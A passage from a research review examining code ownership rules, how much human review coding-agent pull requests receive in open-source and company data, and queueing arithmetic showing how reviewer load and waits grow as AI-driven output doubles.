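| Designated owners | 1.3 | 1.7 | 28.8% | 36.4% |
| Contribution-based owners | 2.9 | 2.1 | 46.0% | 33.6% |
| Other developers | 2.3 | 2.9 | 25.2% | 30.0% |
| All people | 6.5 | 6.7 | 100% | 100% |

Total human review per PR rose by only 2%, so the change was mostly in who did it. Designated owners did more, contribution-based owners did less, and developers who were neither had the largest increase. The paper's first version reported that designated owners did less approving and merging after adoption, contrary to the revised result.

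CODEOWNERS may not be what moved review away from the people who wrote the code, though it would be worrying if it were. Contribution-based owners' share of newly opened PRs also fell, from 45.6% to 37.2%, and a CODEOWNERS file doesn't decide who writes code. Some of these owners had probably moved on to other work. The "other developers" also include some contribution-based owners whose accounts the researchers couldn't identify.

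The jump at adoption is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A project chooses when to add the file, and may add it just as a new team takes over. Designated owners' own PRs also jumped at adoption, which automatic review requests don't explain. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the requests from other changes at the time.

They also tested whether adoption made reviews faster or lighter. About 65% of projects showed no significant change. Among the others, the trend in merge time bent downward more often than upward (19.3% of all projects against 13.0%), but a downward bend can mean that merge times were still growing, only more slowly. The trend in comments also bent downward more often under the default threshold for a meaningful change, but upward more often with a threshold ten times as strict. This is weak evidence that naming owners speeds up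 reviews.

### Does the named owner know the code?

Lulla and colleagues found that 79% of the 10,287 individual owners were not among their project's 100 most frequent committers. Only 137, or about 1%, were their project's most frequent committer.

The 79% figure makes designated owners sound more remote from the code than they may be. The median project names one individual, but the average is 16, so a minority of projects with very long lists account for nearly all the owners. In a project that large, someone could write every line of a small folder and still not rank among the top 100 contributors. The 79% doesn't measure how much of their *own* files these owners had written or reviewed, which is the relevant figure.

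The paper lists ten owners from outside the top 100, with their activity from 2022 to 2024. Six had reviewed at least one PR, and one of them had reviewed 127. Such reviewers may know the code well without writing much of it, as the earlier research on Qt and OpenStack found. But three of the ten had made no commits, opened no PRs and reviewed nothing. If they still had write access, their approval would satisfy GitHub's owner requirement.

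When designated owners did take part, their PRs had similar numbers of comments and reviews to those of contribution-based owners and took about as long to merge. The differences were negligible, with a Cliff's delta of 0.09 or less on every measure. That is mildly reassuring, although comment counts don't show whether both groups would catch the same faults.

Lists of owners also go out of date. Corbet (2021), in *MAINTAINERS truth and fiction*, compared the Linux kernel's MAINTAINERS file with the record of who had worked on each part. Of 2,280 listed subsystems, 367 had no maintainer or one who had never appeared in the Git history. Many of these contained code for obsolete hardware that rarely needed changes, so Corbet also searched for subsystems with at least 50 commits in about the past year but no maintainer active in the last six months.

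Corbet found 30. In eight, the entry was out of date and somebody else, often from the same company, was doing the job. Another 17 seemed to have no real maintainer, though a reader pointed out that one of those did have an active maintainer, who was using a slightly different email address. The other five had overly broad entries or listed a company address instead of a person. Corbet himself was listed as the maintainer of all the kernel's documentation, and admitted that he couldn't be said to maintain many of the files. He still concluded that most subsystems had maintainers who were at least trying to look after them.

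A competent reviewer may have seen a change even if the file's entry is out of date. *Related work to MAINTAINERS truth and fiction* (Bulwahn, 2021) quotes a bachelor's thesis by Pia Eichinger, which found that around 20% of kernel patches were "theoretically wrongly integrated" on a strict reading of the MAINTAINERS file. Eichinger added that the real structure was more complicated than the one in the file. For example, a patch might go through someone who had taken over the subsystem but wasn't listed, which breaks the written rule but may give the change a better reviewer. On GitHub, a compulsory owner review would hold that patch until a listed owner approved it.

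### Before coding agents were common

Lulla and colleagues' data end on 9 October 2024. Accounts that GitHub labels as bots opened only 2.4% of the PRs in the year after adoption, and some of those bots would have been simple tools. The researchers didn't separate agent-written PRs from the rest, and PRs that an agent opened through a developer's account would have looked like the developer's own.

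Designated owners' review actions rose by 61% in the year after adoption, while the number of PRs rose by 27%, so owners apparently had some spare capacity at the time. But this doesn't show how they would cope with a much larger increase. Suppose a project has 100 PRs a month that touch files with a named owner, and owners approve 41 of them, as in the median project. If the number of PRs doubles and owners keep approving the same share, the number without an owner's approval rises from 59 to 118 a month. To keep it at 59, owners would have to approve 141 PRs, more than three times as many as before. If their approval is compulsory, they have to approve all 200 or leave some PRs waiting.

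## Who reviews agent-written changes in open-source projects?

Most agent-written PRs have no public feedback from a second person. Some of those changes may have merged without anyone reading them. In other cases, the developer who started the agent probably read its work first, or the project had nobody else to ask. Several research teams tried to distinguish these cases in 2026, but nearly all used the same collection of PRs from the first seven months of 2025.

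### What acceptance measured before agents

Research on human PRs gives little support for judging code quality by how many PRs merge, though studies of coding agents often treat merge counts that way. Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen (2014), in *An Exploratory Study of the Pull-based Software Development Model*, examined 291 projects and found that a fairly small number of factors affected whether a PR merged. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, list the size of the change, how active the files were and the contributor's track record among these factors. Technical problems explained only a small minority of rejections.

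In *Influence of Social and Technical Factors for Evaluating Contribution in GitHub* (2014), Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb found that both social and technical factors influenced whether contributions were accepted. They had started from the popular idea that open source is a meritocracy in which only the code counts.

*Pull Request Decision Explained* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a later and much larger study of 3,347,937 PRs in 11,230 projects, found that the most important factor in the decision was whether the person making it had also submitted the PR. This makes sense because a developer with write access can usually merge her own work, while an outsider has to persuade somebody else to merge it. A project's merge rate therefore partly reflects how many of its submitters have write access. A merge also doesn't show whether anybody read the code or whether the code later broke.

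### One dataset, and mostly one agent

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a dataset of 932,791 pull requests (PRs) that five coding agents wrote in 116,211 GitHub repositories up to 1 August 2025. *VeeReview* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly sample agent-written PRs from this dataset. Most use a subset of 33,596 PRs from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity), because it includes comments, reviews and edits.

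| Agent | PRs in the smaller set | Share | Account that opens the PR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 65% | the developer's |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 15% | the agent's own |
| Devin | 4,827 | 14% | the agent's own |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 5% | the developer's |
| Claude Code | 459 | 1% | the developer's |

Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, attributes the difference in the last column to whether the record lists the person or the agent as the PR's author, which affects every count of reviews. If Jonas starts Codex, reads every line and merges the PR, the record lists him as the author and shows no feedback from anyone else. If he starts Copilot and writes "thanks" before merging, the record lists the agent as the author and shows feedback from a person.

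The dataset has other limits. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), the dataset identifies agents' work by bot accounts, labels that the agents' makers add, and marks in the commits. It misses agent-generated code that a developer submitted without any of these, and some of that code may end up in the human PRs used for comparison. The records also stop within hours of the newest PRs being opened, so studies that keep only closed PRs exclude many of those that waited longest for a review. The dataset contains no private company code and predates the sharp rise in agents' share of GitHub's PRs during 2026.

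Nachuma and Zibran (2026) found in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* that projects had merged 71.5% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests (PRs), closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open. The merge rate was 82.6% for Codex, 53.8% for Devin and 43.0% for Copilot. These rates are not a reliable comparison of the agents' code quality, because many Codex users could merge their own PRs and the agents worked in different projects on different tasks.

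Rejections are also hard to interpret. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) manually examined 353 rejected agent-written PRs from repositories with at least 500 stars, with two people classifying each one. In 126 (35.7%), they found clear evidence that the agent had failed, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 110 (31.2%) were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work, being replaced by a newer version, or being only a test. The remaining 117 (33.1%) contained no sign of why they were rejected.

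Agent failures account for 53% of the rejections with a known reason. If every unexplained rejection was also an agent failure, they would account for 69% of all rejections. So faulty code may well be the reason for most rejections, but a rejected change isn't necessarily faulty.

### Ownership and feedback

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, brought ownership into the study of agent-written PRs. They compared the AIDev PRs with 174,567 human PRs from the same repositories and periods, after removing bots. They then used each repository's history to find who had last changed each line of code, as it stood just before the project's first AI-assisted PR. A contributor's ownership score adds up their shares of all the files:

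*C*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*l*ᵢⱼ ÷ *l*ⱼ)

Here *l*ᵢⱼ is the number of lines in file *j* belonging to contributor *i*, and *l*ⱼ is the total number of lines in file *j*. Someone with 80 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 50 in another scores 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. Someone who wrote all of one three-line file and nothing else also scores 1.

The researchers divided contributors into leading owners (the upper half of the ranking), lesser owners (the lower half), and non-owners, who have no lines at all. Leading owners are a broad group, since a project where 200 people have lines has 100 of them. The score also covers the whole project rather than the files a PR touches, and it describes the person who submitted the PR, not the reviewer, so the study can't show how often owners reviewed agents' changes to their own files.

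The table below covers closed PRs. Its last column, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the share of merged PRs that no person other than the submitter commented on or reviewed.

| Submitter | Closed PRs | Merged | Comments per merged PR | Reviews per merged PR | Merged with no outside human feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading owner without AI | 60,466 | 89.7% | 2.58 | 4.98 | 14.7% |
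| Lesser owner without AI | 6,258 | 86.0% | 2.53 | 4.76 | 23.0% |
| Non-owner without AI | 102,526 | 78.4% | 2.99 | 5.52 | 23.0% |
| Leading owner with AI | 6,768 | 73.2% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 60.7% |
| Lesser owner with AI | 944 | 73.3% | 0.62 | 0.03 | 57.5% |
| Non-owner with AI | 16,053 | 84.8% | 0.18 | 0.15 | 86.8% |
| Agent's own account | 8,596 | 55.3% | 3.25 | 3.21 | 1.7% |

Without AI, non-owners get more comments and reviews than leading owners, and their PRs merge less often. With AI, non-owners get the least feedback, and their PRs merge most often. These PRs took an average of 0.18 days to merge, or a little over four hours, compared with 3.68 days for non-owners' PRs without AI.

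The paper's abstract says that about 80% of non-owners' AI-assisted PRs merged without explicit review. That figure matches the rate for all merged AI-assisted PRs from people's accounts (79.0%). The rate for non-owners alone is 86.8%.

The reversal is clear in the merge rates and the average amount of feedback, but not in the last column. Even without AI, non-owners' PRs were more likely than leading owners' to merge with no outside feedback (23.0% against 14.7%). Some non-owners' PRs evidently drew long discussions while others drew none. The more striking difference is that a far higher share of PRs merged with no outside feedback when AI was used, for owners and non-owners alike.

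An approval counts as a review, so apparently no second person approved the PRs in the last column, even without comment. Either the project did not require approval, or an administrator bypassed the requirement.

### Were the non-owners really outsiders?

Many of the "non-owners" behind the 86.8% figure probably had write access and merged their own AI-written code. Someone without write access can't merge a PR on GitHub, so if these contributors had been strangers to the projects, maintainers would have had to merge thousands of their PRs without comment, in about four hours on average.

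Two other studies support this. Yoshioka and colleagues found that, among merged PRs in AIDev, the submitter had done the merging for 77.5% of the agent-written ones and 57.6% of the human ones. Russo looked at who had started the agents in 317 repositories with enough PRs of both kinds to compare. Owners or members of the repository had started 43.8% of the agent-written PRs, collaborators or contributors 32.1%, and outsiders 3.7%. He couldn't identify who had started the rest, nearly all of which were Devin's. His sample is smaller than that of Gao and colleagues, in which non-owners submitted 67.5% of the AI-assisted PRs. Even so, the two results are hard to reconcile unless many of those non-owners were insiders.

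The researchers could have counted some insiders as non-owners for several reasons. They measured ownership only once, before the first AI-assisted PR, so a developer who joined in March and had opened 300 PRs by July would still count as a non-owner. They also credited each line to the last person who changed it, so early authors got no credit for code that others had since rewritten. And they didn't match usernames belonging to the same person, so a founder who had committed under an old username could appear to own nothing in her own project.

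Only 1.7% of the merged PRs from agents' own accounts lacked outside human feedback, which seems to suggest the opposite. But comparing these PRs with those from people's accounts is largely a comparison between products, because the number in the first group is close to the total for Copilot and Devin, and the number in the second almost equals the total for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. Any comment from the developer who started a PR counts as outside feedback if Copilot opened it, but not if Codex opened it through the developer's account.

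The 1.7% is probably also too low. Gao and colleagues' table implies that about 14,300 agent-written PRs had feedback from another person. That is more than the roughly 13,300 PRs (39.7% of the 33,596) that Russo found had feedback from any account other than the author's, including bots. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can miss bots in quieter repositories, so they may have counted some bot feedback as human.

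A developer who reads her own agent's work may or may not count as a reviewer, depending partly on the definition. She didn't write the code, so she may notice faults that its author would overlook. But she chose the task, wants the result and may have steered the agent through several attempts. GitHub treats her much like an author by not counting her approval of Copilot's PR toward the required number of approvals. If she reads the change carefully, a person has seen it before the merge, but not an independent one. The public record usually doesn't show whether she read it.

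### Projects with only one reviewer

Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, counted the people involved in 25,264 pull requests (PRs) by Codex, Copilot and Claude Code in 2,361 repositories between May and July 2025. In 78.9% of the PRs, one person was both the reviewer and the only human who committed code. In another 9.8%, one person acted as reviewer and no human committed anything.

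These figures don't mean that one person read 88.7% of the changes. Only 24.2% of agent-written PRs in AIDev had a formal review, according to Russo, so Raida and Hou's reviewers apparently include people who only merged or closed a PR. The count of human committers may also be too high, because an agent can commit under a developer's name without leaving a recognisable mark. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* describes a developer who reads the agent's code, fixes what needs fixing and merges it, but the data can't establish all of that.

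Raida told Help Net Security that 81.2% of the PRs with one person involved merged, almost the same as the 80.3% of those with several. This could mean that second reviewers rarely stop a change, but projects may also call in a second person for different kinds of work. New features were the most common type of PR among those with one person, and fixes among those with several.

Small projects account for much of the pattern. The 343 projects with one to five contributors averaged 50.2 agent-written PRs each, compared with 5.6 in medium-sized projects and 6.7 in large ones. The typical project of any size had only one or two, so a few very active small projects must have raised the average. Small projects produced between half and two thirds of all the PRs, though this estimate is rough because the paper's averages don't quite add up to its total. Raida told Help Net Security that even in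 small projects with more than 30 agent-written PRs, most of those PRs had a single reviewer.

In a project with one contributor, there is no second person to review anything, whether or not an agent wrote it. This can distort a comparison of review rates even when the human and agent-written PRs come from the same repositories. Suppose a large project receives 1,000 human PRs and 10 agent-written ones, and reviews them all. A solo developer opens 10 PRs by hand and 1,000 with an agent, and nobody reviews any of them. Across both projects, 99% of the human PRs had a review but only 1% of the agent-written ones did, although neither project treated the two kinds differently.

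Gao and colleagues combined PRs across repositories, so their table can't separate the use of AI from the kind of project where people used it most. Russo found that differences between repositories accounted for about 78% of the variation in whether an agent-written PR drew any review or comment, even after he allowed for the agent, the size and type of the change, and the repository's size, age, popularity, language and activity.

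Few projects had set rules that might explain these differences. Gao and colleagues checked documents from 145 repositories by hand and found guidance on using AI agents in 19. They had chosen documents containing words such as "agent" or "Copilot", so the share among all projects is probably lower. Russo found a stated rule for agents' contributions in only 7 of 316 repositories.

### Comparing PRs in the same projects

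*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review of any kind for 61.4% of the 33,596 agent-written pull requests it examined. Agents alone had reviewed another 22.7%, so 84% had no recorded human review.

In the repositories for which AIDev also includes a sample of human PRs, the researchers found that people took part in 30.1% of the agent-written PRs and 30.8% of the human ones. Their counts imply a rate of only about 10% for agent-written PRs in the remaining repositories. The overall rate therefore seems to be low largely because of which repositories the agents were working in.

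The study probably counted only comments in a PR's general discussion, so its result is not the strong evidence against a lack of scrutiny specific to agents that a count of every review would be. A PR approved without a comment would count as unreviewed. The study's total of 39,122 "reviews" equals the number of discussion comments in AIDev, which stores formal approvals and comments on particular lines separately. The 38.6% of PRs it treats as reviewed also matches the share that Russo found to have at least one comment.

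In the table from Gao and colleagues, human PRs had their largest lead over agent-written ones in formal reviews. Two kinds of PR can have equal rates of discussion while one gets many more formal reviews. About 80% of the merged human PRs in Gao's study had feedback from another person, compared with 31% in the study by Duma and colleagues. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) reports that Khelifi and others found people intervening in a smaller share of agent-written PRs than of human ones. This suggests a real gap, though Khelifi's data also combined many projects.

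Merge times provide clearer evidence. Russo compared agent-written and human PRs in repositories with at least ten of each, and took at most 200 of either kind from each repository, which limited the influence of the busiest projects. Among resolved PRs, 9.6% of the agent-written ones were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of the human ones.

Two minutes is too short to examine most changes after the PR opens, though a developer may have already read the code in the agent's own interface. Merging an agent's change this quickly carries the risk that nobody has worked through the code, whereas a developer who merges her own handwritten change has at least worked through it while writing.

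Gao and colleagues suspect that people were giving AI the easy tasks, which would need less review, but they didn't test this. Russo's data offer little support for the idea. Within the same repositories, the median PR changed three files whether or not an agent wrote it, and agents' PRs changed somewhat more lines. But size is a poor measure of difficulty, since renaming something across fifty files may need less thought than changing one line of a payment calculation.

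### When a second person takes part

Using regression, Nachuma and Zibran found that having at least one review was the strongest predictor of whether an agent-written PR was merged, even after they controlled for the agent and the size of the change. They suggest that reviewers choose to spend time on changes that look likely to succeed. Part of the link may also be automatic, because a project that requires an approval can't normally merge a PR without a review. Nachuma and Zibran don't say whether they excluded reviews by bots.

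In models by Yoshioka and colleagues, each additional reviewer comment raised the odds of merging by 2.7% for human PRs but lowered them by 2.8% for agent-written ones. This seems to contradict the previous result, but both can be right because the previous result concerns whether reviewers looked at a PR at all, and this one concerns how many comments they left. A review may be just a quick approval, but a long series of comments often means that something is wrong with the PR.

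Nachuma and Zibran also read 60 PRs, half of them merged. In all 30 merged cases, reviewers gave specific feedback and the agent revised its work in response. These cases show how a review can succeed, but they aren't typical, because the researchers chose them partly on purpose. Peralta and colleagues sampled 364 merged PRs, stratified across agents and repositories, and found such a feedback loop in only 28 (7.7%). In another 28, a reviewer added commits before merging. They found neither in the remaining 288 (79.1%).

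Results varied widely by agent. Of the 167 merged Codex PRs, 165 had neither a feedback loop nor a reviewer's commits, while 29 of the 49 merged Copilot PRs had one or the other. Peralta and colleagues drew their sample from PRs they call "human-reviewed", but they had removed only 1,249 of 11,048 PRs for lacking human comments. Many of the remaining PRs may have had no review by a second person.

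Some human comments on an agent's PR are instructions to the agent. In the repositories where Duma and colleagues compared agent-written and human-written PRs, commands, such as to fix a failing check, made up 25.9% of human comments on agent-written PRs and 1.6% on human-written ones. Excluding these and other commands to bots, people left an average of 0.43 comments per agent-written PR and 0.74 per human-written PR. The remaining comments include remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), which someone can write without reading the change.

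A reviewer who repeatedly asks an agent for fixes may be examining its work closely or only passing on error messages from the tests. Zhong and others analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code (cited in Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*). Comparisons like this cover only code that someone reviewed, so there could still be less review overall if some PRs get several rounds and many get none.

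More recent data show that some reviewers bring knowledge of the wider project. Farrag collected PRs opened up to 1 October 2026, though only from repositories that had appeared in AIDev. He examined 92,042 comments on specific lines in agent-written PRs, excluding comments by bots and the PRs' own authors. In 6.5% of them, the reviewer named something elsewhere in the repository, such as an existing function that the agent could have used. The true share is probably higher, because his method misses many such references. He found no reliable evidence that the share grew faster with repository size for agent-written PRs than for human-written ones.

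These comments are direct evidence that a reviewer knew more than the diff showed, which few other measures provide. They don't show whether the reviewer owned the code, because a contribution-based owner, a designated owner or a helpful user could all have pointed out the same function.

Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners with code review experience what they wanted from AI-written PRs. Respondents' willingness to review one depended on whether it had a limited scope, a reason that fitted the project, and evidence beyond passing automated tests. It also depended on whether the contributor answered questions and whether someone identifiable would be responsible for the code after it merged. These are stated preferences, and respondents may be less strict when they have many PRs to review. In many of the projects that Raida and Hou studied, the person responsible after the merge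 would have to be the developer who had started the agent and merged its work.

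## What happens to reviewers when output doubles?

Even an owner who takes every review request seriously has limited time for reviews. Agents can multiply the number of changes without adding to that time, so a surge in output threatens the third condition for oversight, enough time to examine the change. Arithmetic for a single owner shows the options, and the records of a company that set out to double its output in 2025 show which it chose.

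### One owner's week

Suppose Ines, who owns the Python files in the earlier example, has eight hours a week for review and needs 30 minutes for a typical change. She can review 16 changes a week. She receives 12, which take six hours and leave her two to spare.

Her colleagues then start using agents and send her 24 changes a week, or 12 hours of work. If her approval is compulsory, something has to give:

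- She keeps reading at the same pace, and the backlog grows by eight changes a week. After ten weeks, 80 changes are waiting, which is five weeks of work.
- She spends 20 minutes on each change instead of 30. The hours now balance exactly, but every change gets a third less attention.
- The project names a second owner who also has eight hours. Together they can review 32 changes a week, and each is as busy as Ines was before.

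### Why waits climb before the hours run out

Dividing hours by minutes makes it look as if Ines is fine until the 16th change. In practice, waits become long well before that. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for one person handling one queue:

mean time in system = service time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

A change's time in the system runs from its arrival to the end of its review. Utilisation is the share of Ines's review time that incoming changes take up. At 12 changes a week, utilisation is 75%, so the average change spends 30 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 120 minutes in the system, 90 of them waiting. These minutes count only her review time. She reviews for eight hours a week, or about an hour and a half a day over five days, so two hours of review time is a little over one working day.

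| Changes a week | Utilisation | Mean time in system | In working days | Average number waiting or under review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 50% | 1 hour | 0.6 | 1 |
| 12 | 75% | 2 hours | 1.25 | 3 |
| 14 | 87.5% | 4 hours | 2.5 | 7 |
| 15 | 94% | 8 hours | 5 | 15 |
| 16 or more | 100% or more | keeps growing | keeps growing | keeps growing |

A 25% increase, from 12 changes a week to 15, makes the average change take four times as long to get through review because changes arrive in bunches. Ines can't use a quiet Monday to review five changes that arrive on Thursday afternoon. She has to work through them in the spare time that follows, and the less she has, the more likely the next bunch is to arrive before she finishes.

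The formula holds if changes arrive at random around a steady average, independently of each other, and Ines takes them in order. Review times must also follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. Code review doesn't fit these conditions exactly. A developer running several agents may open ten PRs at once, which makes waits longer than random arrivals would. If every review took exactly 30 minutes, the average wait at 75% utilisation would be 45 minutes instead of 90. Ines may also work late when the queue gets long. The figures in the table are therefore illustrations, but waits generally climb steeply near full capacity when arrivals are irregular.

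It also means 20-minute reviews wouldn't solve her problem. At 24 changes a week, they would put her at 100% utilisation, with no spare time to recover from a busy day. She would have to cut each review to about 17 minutes to get back to an average turnaround of two hours per change, and to 15 minutes, half of what she used to spend, to have two spare hours a week again.

### Idle reviewers beside a full queue

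Strict owner routing lengthens the waits because it divides reviewers into separate queues. If only Ines can approve changes to the Python files, a colleague with a free afternoon can comment on the changes waiting for her but can't clear them. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) describes how, with separate queues, one server can sit idle while jobs wait at another. A single central queue prevents this and, at the same load per server, can substantially reduce both the average delay and the chance of any delay.

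Suppose Priya also has eight hours a week and needs 30 minutes per change, and the two owners together receive 24 changes a week. The next table compares three ways of dividing the work under the same assumptions.

| Arrangement | Mean time in system for Ines's changes | Mean time in system for Priya's changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate queues, 12 changes each | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Separate queues, 18 for Ines and 6 for Priya | keeps growing | 48 minutes |
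| One shared queue | 1 hour 9 minutes | 1 hour 9 minutes |

In the second row, Ines falls two changes further behind every week while Priya has five hours to spare. Together they have enough time for all 24 changes, but the routing rule prevents Priya from using her spare hours to review changes in Ines's queue.

When a CODEOWNERS file lists two owners on the same line, either can approve a change, so they come closer to sharing a queue. But GitHub sends the review request to both, so they still have to agree on who takes which change. Otherwise both may read the same change, or each may leave it to the other.

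Larger groups of reviewers gain more from sharing a queue. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues explain a common staffing rule that sets the number of servers, here reviewers, at the load plus a multiple of the load's square root. With a multiple of one, work that would fully occupy nine reviewers needs 12, and work that would fully occupy 36 needs 42, so spare capacity falls from 25% of the staff to 14%. Forty-two owners with separate queues don't get this saving, because each needs her own spare capacity.

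The sharing can be partial. *Flexible Queueing Architectures* (2015) proves that very large systems can handle widely varying loads with short delays even when each server can take work from only a few queues. If the overlaps are well chosen, the number of queues per server has to grow only somewhat faster than the logarithm of the total number of queues. *Queuing with future information* (2012) recounts a related result for a system in which most capacity is reserved for individual queues and a small part serves whichever queue is longest. As the load approaches capacity, delays in this system grow exponentially more slowly than with fully separate queues.

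These models treat servers as interchangeable, but reviewers aren't. Priya would have to take over six of Ines's reviews a week to bring Ines back to 12. If each takes Priya 45 minutes because she doesn't know the code, she would spend four and a half hours on them and have 30 minutes to spare. That is still better than a growing backlog, but it uses up most of the benefit, and Priya may miss faults that Ines would have caught.

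People can also work differently when they share a queue. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, a study of a hospital emergency department from 2007 to 2010, found that patients' average stay was 17% shorter, and their wait 9% shorter, when each physician had a dedicated queue. In *Pooling Queues with Strategic Servers*, Armony, Roels and Song (2021) attribute such results partly to "customer ownership", workers' sense that they are responsible for particular customers. Song, Armony and Roels (2024) again found that pooled queues could be less efficient, in two online experiments set in health care. *Pooling Agents for Customer-Intensive Services* argues on theoretical grounds that workers who share a queue and earn bonuses for volume may rush to serve more customers, which lowers quality.

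None of this research concerns code, but it suggests that owner routing has an advantage beyond expertise. Ines may clear her queue faster because she knows nobody else will. Load-aware assignment, which sends each change to whichever qualified owner is least busy, might keep some of that motivation while using more of the idle time. But an owner with 12 hours of reviews and eight hours to do them in has the same three choices, however responsible she feels.

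### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within a year by using AI. He measured it in merged PRs per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools and later gave its internal records to outside researchers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses those records to track 802 developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026. It is the most detailed public account of how such growth in output affects review.

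The average active developer's output doubled, from 21.2 PRs opened a month between January and April 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company was labelling about 90% of its PRs as created by AI, up from almost none before the goal.

To estimate how much of the increase came from the tools, the researchers used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares developers who started using AI in different months with their own earlier output. Had everyone started in the same month, nothing could separate the tools from whatever else changed at that time. The basic model is:

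log(PRs) = *a* + *b* × *Adopted* + *c* × *Post* + error

Here *a* is a separate constant for each developer, which accounts for some people always opening more PRs than others. *Adopted* is 1 in months when the developer used one of the two main AI tools, and *Post* is 1 in every month after the email. The model covers the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. The 113 of them who never adopted either tool show how output was changing regardless of adoption.

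The estimate for *b* was 0.354, which means 42% more PRs after adoption. The estimated increase fell to 22% when the researchers controlled for all company-wide monthly changes, and to between 14% and 18% with two methods that don't use earlier adopters as a comparison for later ones. Neither of the last two estimates was statistically significant at the 5% level. The gain grew with time, and developers' output had about doubled nine months after adoption.

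Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily, and the early adopters were already more productive. Output was flat in the months before each person's adoption, which makes it less likely that developers just happened to adopt the tools during a busy spell. But the comparison group included some AI use, since 36 of its 113 members had at least one PR with the company's AI label. He and colleagues regard the gain as closer to an upper bound than an average for the industry, because the company was young, keen on AI and gave developers generous access to it.

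The volume of PRs matters more to reviewers than its cause, because they have to deal with the PRs whether those come from better tools, longer hours or pressure to meet the target.

Total PR volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of people acting as reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the number of PRs per reviewer roughly doubled. Dividing 3.1 by the growth in PRs per developer suggests that the number of active developers also grew by about half. The number of reviewers therefore kept pace with the number of authors, and the load per reviewer doubled because each author produced about twice as many PRs. A new colleague can relieve Ines by reviewing, but if he also writes code with agents, he adds PRs that she or someone else has to review.

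Reviewers had twice as many PRs each, and the median PR grew from 35 lines to 61. The share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, so developers were not meeting the target by splitting their work into smaller PRs, which would have made the load look heavier than it was. Some of the added length may come from AI tools using more lines to do the same thing.

The growth was also uneven across the code. Adoption raised output by about 44% in repositories dating from 2022 or later, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. Under strict owner routing, most of the extra requests would go to the owners of the newer code, as in the lopsided case of Ines and Priya. He and colleagues didn't report how load varied between reviewers in different parts of the codebase, or whether reviewers owned the code they reviewed.

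### A smaller share of changes with a human reader

The share of PRs with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, in which someone wrote a comment, fell from about 39% to 21%. The share approved without comment stayed at around half. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review soon after the goal was set.

Late in the period, the company also began sending PRs through AI review and automatic approval. For those PRs, an automated system both read the code and decided whether to approve it. He and colleagues don't give the number of these PRs, and most of their data predate the change.

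These review figures compare the whole company over time. Unlike the productivity estimates, they have no comparison group, so part of the fall could come from a deliberate policy change that would have happened even with less volume. But the timing of the delays suggests that the queue came before any such change. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose during 2025, peaking near 66 hours. It fell in early 2026, mainly because fewer PRs went through careful review. For PRs with a substantive human review, the 90th percentile rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026.

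He and colleagues also compared AI-labelled PRs with unlabelled PRs by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled PRs received about 9% more human comments and took 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision. They were about as likely as unlabelled PRs to receive a human review, whereas in the public GitHub data, agent-written PRs had far fewer formal reviews. This suggests that the fall in human review at this company was not specific to AI-labelled code. By the end, though, only about one PR in ten lacked the label, which left few for comparison.

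### Counting the reviews

A percentage of PRs can fall while the number of PRs it represents rises. He and colleagues measure the growth in volume against a baseline of January to April 2025, but they don't state which months the 89% and 39% come from. There were 310 PRs in April 2026 for every 100 at baseline. If the percentages cover the same periods, they convert as follows.

| Human review of the PR | Before, per 100 PRs | After, per 310 PRs | Growth |
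| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| None | 11 | 99 | 9 times |

People probably commented on more PRs than before, even though the share of PRs they commented on fell by almost half. This conclusion doesn't depend much on which months are compared. The share of merged PRs with a substantive review peaked at about 48%. Even from that starting point, the number with a substantive review would have risen from 48 to 65 for every 100 PRs merged at the start. It would have fallen only if the starting share had been above 65%.

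The number of PRs that nobody reviewed rose much faster, from 11 to 99. Human review at the company therefore grew, but it covered a smaller share of the changes. Whether oversight became worse depends partly on which changes went unreviewed. The company lost little if they were mostly routine updates that an owner would have approved with little scrutiny, but it may have lost a great deal if they included changes to payments or access controls. The study has no information on how risky the unreviewed PRs were.

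The doubling of reviewers' load also needs qualifying, because the conversion counts all the PRs available per reviewer, including those that no person opened. PRs with a human review rose from 89 to 211, but there were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the increase per reviewer was about 1.6 times.

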